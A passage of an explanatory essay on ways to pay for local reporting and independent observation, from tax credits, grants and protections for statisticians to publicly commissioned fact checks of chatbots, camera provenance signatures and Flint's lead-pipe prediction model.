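Illinois's higher rate for new positions addresses a common problem with such subsidies, which is that they also pay for jobs that weren't at risk. If a newspaper has ten reporters and would have dismissed one without the credit, then at $25,000 each the state pays $250,000 to save one job. There seem to be no good estimates of how many jobs these programmes have saved. A credit for employers also doesn't help a county that has no newsroom left to claim it.

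Because a formula sets the amount, no official has to approve of a newsroom's coverage. Officials have more discretion over advertising. According to Rebuild Local News, Maryland's governor has told state agencies to prioritise local news when they buy advertisements. This may help small papers, but research from Argentina suggests it needs strict rules. Rafael Di Tella and Ignacio Franceschelli (2011) studied the front pages of four national newspapers and found that those receiving more government advertising gave less space to government corruption. If a council were a paper's largest advertiser, the paper's reporter could similarly be discouraged from asking why the council dropped two rows.

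In Britain, the BBC uses part of its licence fee to fund about 165 local democracy reporters, who attend public meetings and cover councils and other public bodies. They work for local news organisations and share their stories with hundreds of outlets. A council doesn't choose its reporter and can't cut off the funding. However, the largest newspaper groups won most of the original contracts, and critics worry that the scheme lets them cover councils without spending their own money.

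### Grants and public broadcasters

Donors can support newsrooms that a tax credit would miss. Press Forward, a coalition of American foundations, promised in 2023 to give more than $500 million over five years. In 2024 it gave $100,000 each to 205 small newsrooms. One of those grants could pay a reporter in the town for a year or two, but then the newsroom would have to find other money. Donors also have favourite subjects, and some foundations' money comes from the technology industry.

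Public broadcasting can support reporting more steadily, but only while legislators agree to fund it. In 2025 the US Congress withdrew $1.1 billion that it had already approved for public broadcasting, and the corporation that distributed federal money to stations has since closed. Rural stations depended most on that money. Michigan Public, the radio station that reported on Flint, gets most of its income from listeners and other donors.

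### Legal protection for statisticians

Statistical offices need protection from the governments that pay them. In Britain, a 2007 law created a statistics authority that answers to Parliament instead of ministers. This makes it harder for a minister to suppress an unwelcome figure, but it didn't prevent the collapse in responses to the Labour Force Survey. Statistical offices also need enough money to send interviewers to people's homes.

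Even strong rules may not protect an individual official. Andreas Georgiou, who ran Greece's statistical office after the country's debt crisis began, published a corrected deficit figure that the EU's statisticians accepted. A Greek court later gave him a suspended prison sentence for publishing it without first seeking approval from the office's board. President Trump dismissed Erika McEntarfer, the head of the U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistics, even though the position has a four-year term. One possible reform would let the president remove the bureau's head only for misconduct, but recent American court decisions have made such protections uncertain.

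### Observation commissioned for AI

Sulzberger says he would welcome technology companies spending serious money on reporters of their own. OpenAI did something close to this on a small scale in 2025, when it agreed to help pay for Axios to open local newsrooms in four American cities, including Pittsburgh and Huntsville. The deal adds local reporters, but OpenAI can stop paying when the contract ends. So far the money doesn't seem to have made Axios timid. Axios' *Historic NYT v. OpenAI copyright battle heats up* (2026) warns that a ruling for OpenAI would be a "massive blow to the publishing industry". One article is weak evidence, though, and coverage of a scandal at OpenAI would be a harder test.

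A developer or a government safety institute could also commission observations to test models. Vincent and colleagues argue that auditors need information that an AI system hasn't seen, and that such information becomes harder to find if AI companies control most valuable information. Nobody seems to run a regular public programme of this kind for ordinary facts about the world.

Suppose a safety institute picks 500 towns at random and pays a local person $100 to establish one recent fact in each, such as which homes the water department tested last week. The institute asks several chatbots about these facts before publishing them. If a chatbot gets 80 percent right, the institute has an estimate of its accuracy on such questions with a margin of error of about 3.5 percentage points, for $50,000 plus the cost of running the test. Random selection ensures that the sample includes small towns.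 The institute can publish everything afterwards, but it then has to collect new facts for the next round.

Paying $100 per fact would also tempt people to invent answers without leaving home. An experiment in Gujarat, India, shows how a programme might deal with this. Esther Duflo and colleagues (2013) studied inspectors who measured pollution at 473 industrial plants. Under the usual system, plants chose and paid their own inspectors, who often reported readings just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. For a random group of plants, the researchers assigned the inspectors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other people repeat some measurements. In the second year they also paid more for accuracy. These inspectors were 80 percent less likely than those under the usual system to report falsely that a reading met the standard, and the plants they inspected reduced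 their pollution.

The experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't show which mattered most. But it suggests that AI companies could pay for observations without choosing the observers, by contributing to a fund that someone else manages. The manager would need to be free to publish results that embarrassed a contributor.

Publishing results can make spot checks more useful. In 2003 Brazil's federal government began auditing the spending of towns chosen by public lottery and posting the reports online. Claudio Ferraz and Frederico Finan (2008) found that voters punished mayors whose audits revealed corruption, especially in towns with a local radio station. A later study by Eric Avis, Ferraz and Finan estimated that an audit reduced future corruption by 8 percent. Published checks of chatbots might similarly matter more where a local reporter could explain the results to users.

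### Records of who observed what

An observation is easier to trust if a record shows who made it, when and with what equipment. The custody forms in Flint recorded this on paper. For photographs and video, a group that includes Adobe, Microsoft and the BBC has developed a standard called C2PA. A camera that supports it attaches a digital signature when it takes a picture, and editing software can add a record of later changes. Leica, Sony and Nikon sell such cameras.

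In 2025 a photographer found a way to make a Nikon camera sign an image it hadn't taken, and Nikon cancelled the certificates it had issued. Many social media sites also remove the signed record when someone uploads a picture. Even an intact signature can't show whether someone staged the scene in front of the camera.

Detailed records can endanger the people they identify. A reporter in an authoritarian country may not want her name and location attached to a video, and a water official who leaks a table certainly won't. The C2PA standard allows a photographer to stay anonymous, but a newsroom then has to vouch for her, as it would for any other confidential source.

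### Making fieldwork cheaper

AI could also make the same money pay for more observation by helping inspectors decide where to look. When Flint began replacing its lead pipes, nobody knew which homes had them because the city's records were incomplete and often wrong. Jacob Abernethy, Eric Schwartz and colleagues built a model that predicted where crews would find lead, using each home's age, value and location and the results of earlier digging.

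In 2017, while the city used the model, about 70 percent of the homes that crews dug up had pipes that needed replacing. In 2018 a new contractor stopped using it. Alexis Madrigal reported in the Atlantic that crews dug at more than 10,000 homes that year and found lead pipes at only about 15 percent. Part of the drop was to be expected, because crews had already dug up many of the homes most likely to need new pipes. The city went back to the model in 2019 under a legal settlement.

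Some residents disliked the model because crews would skip a house with a low predicted risk while digging next door, and these residents wanted someone to look at their own pipes.
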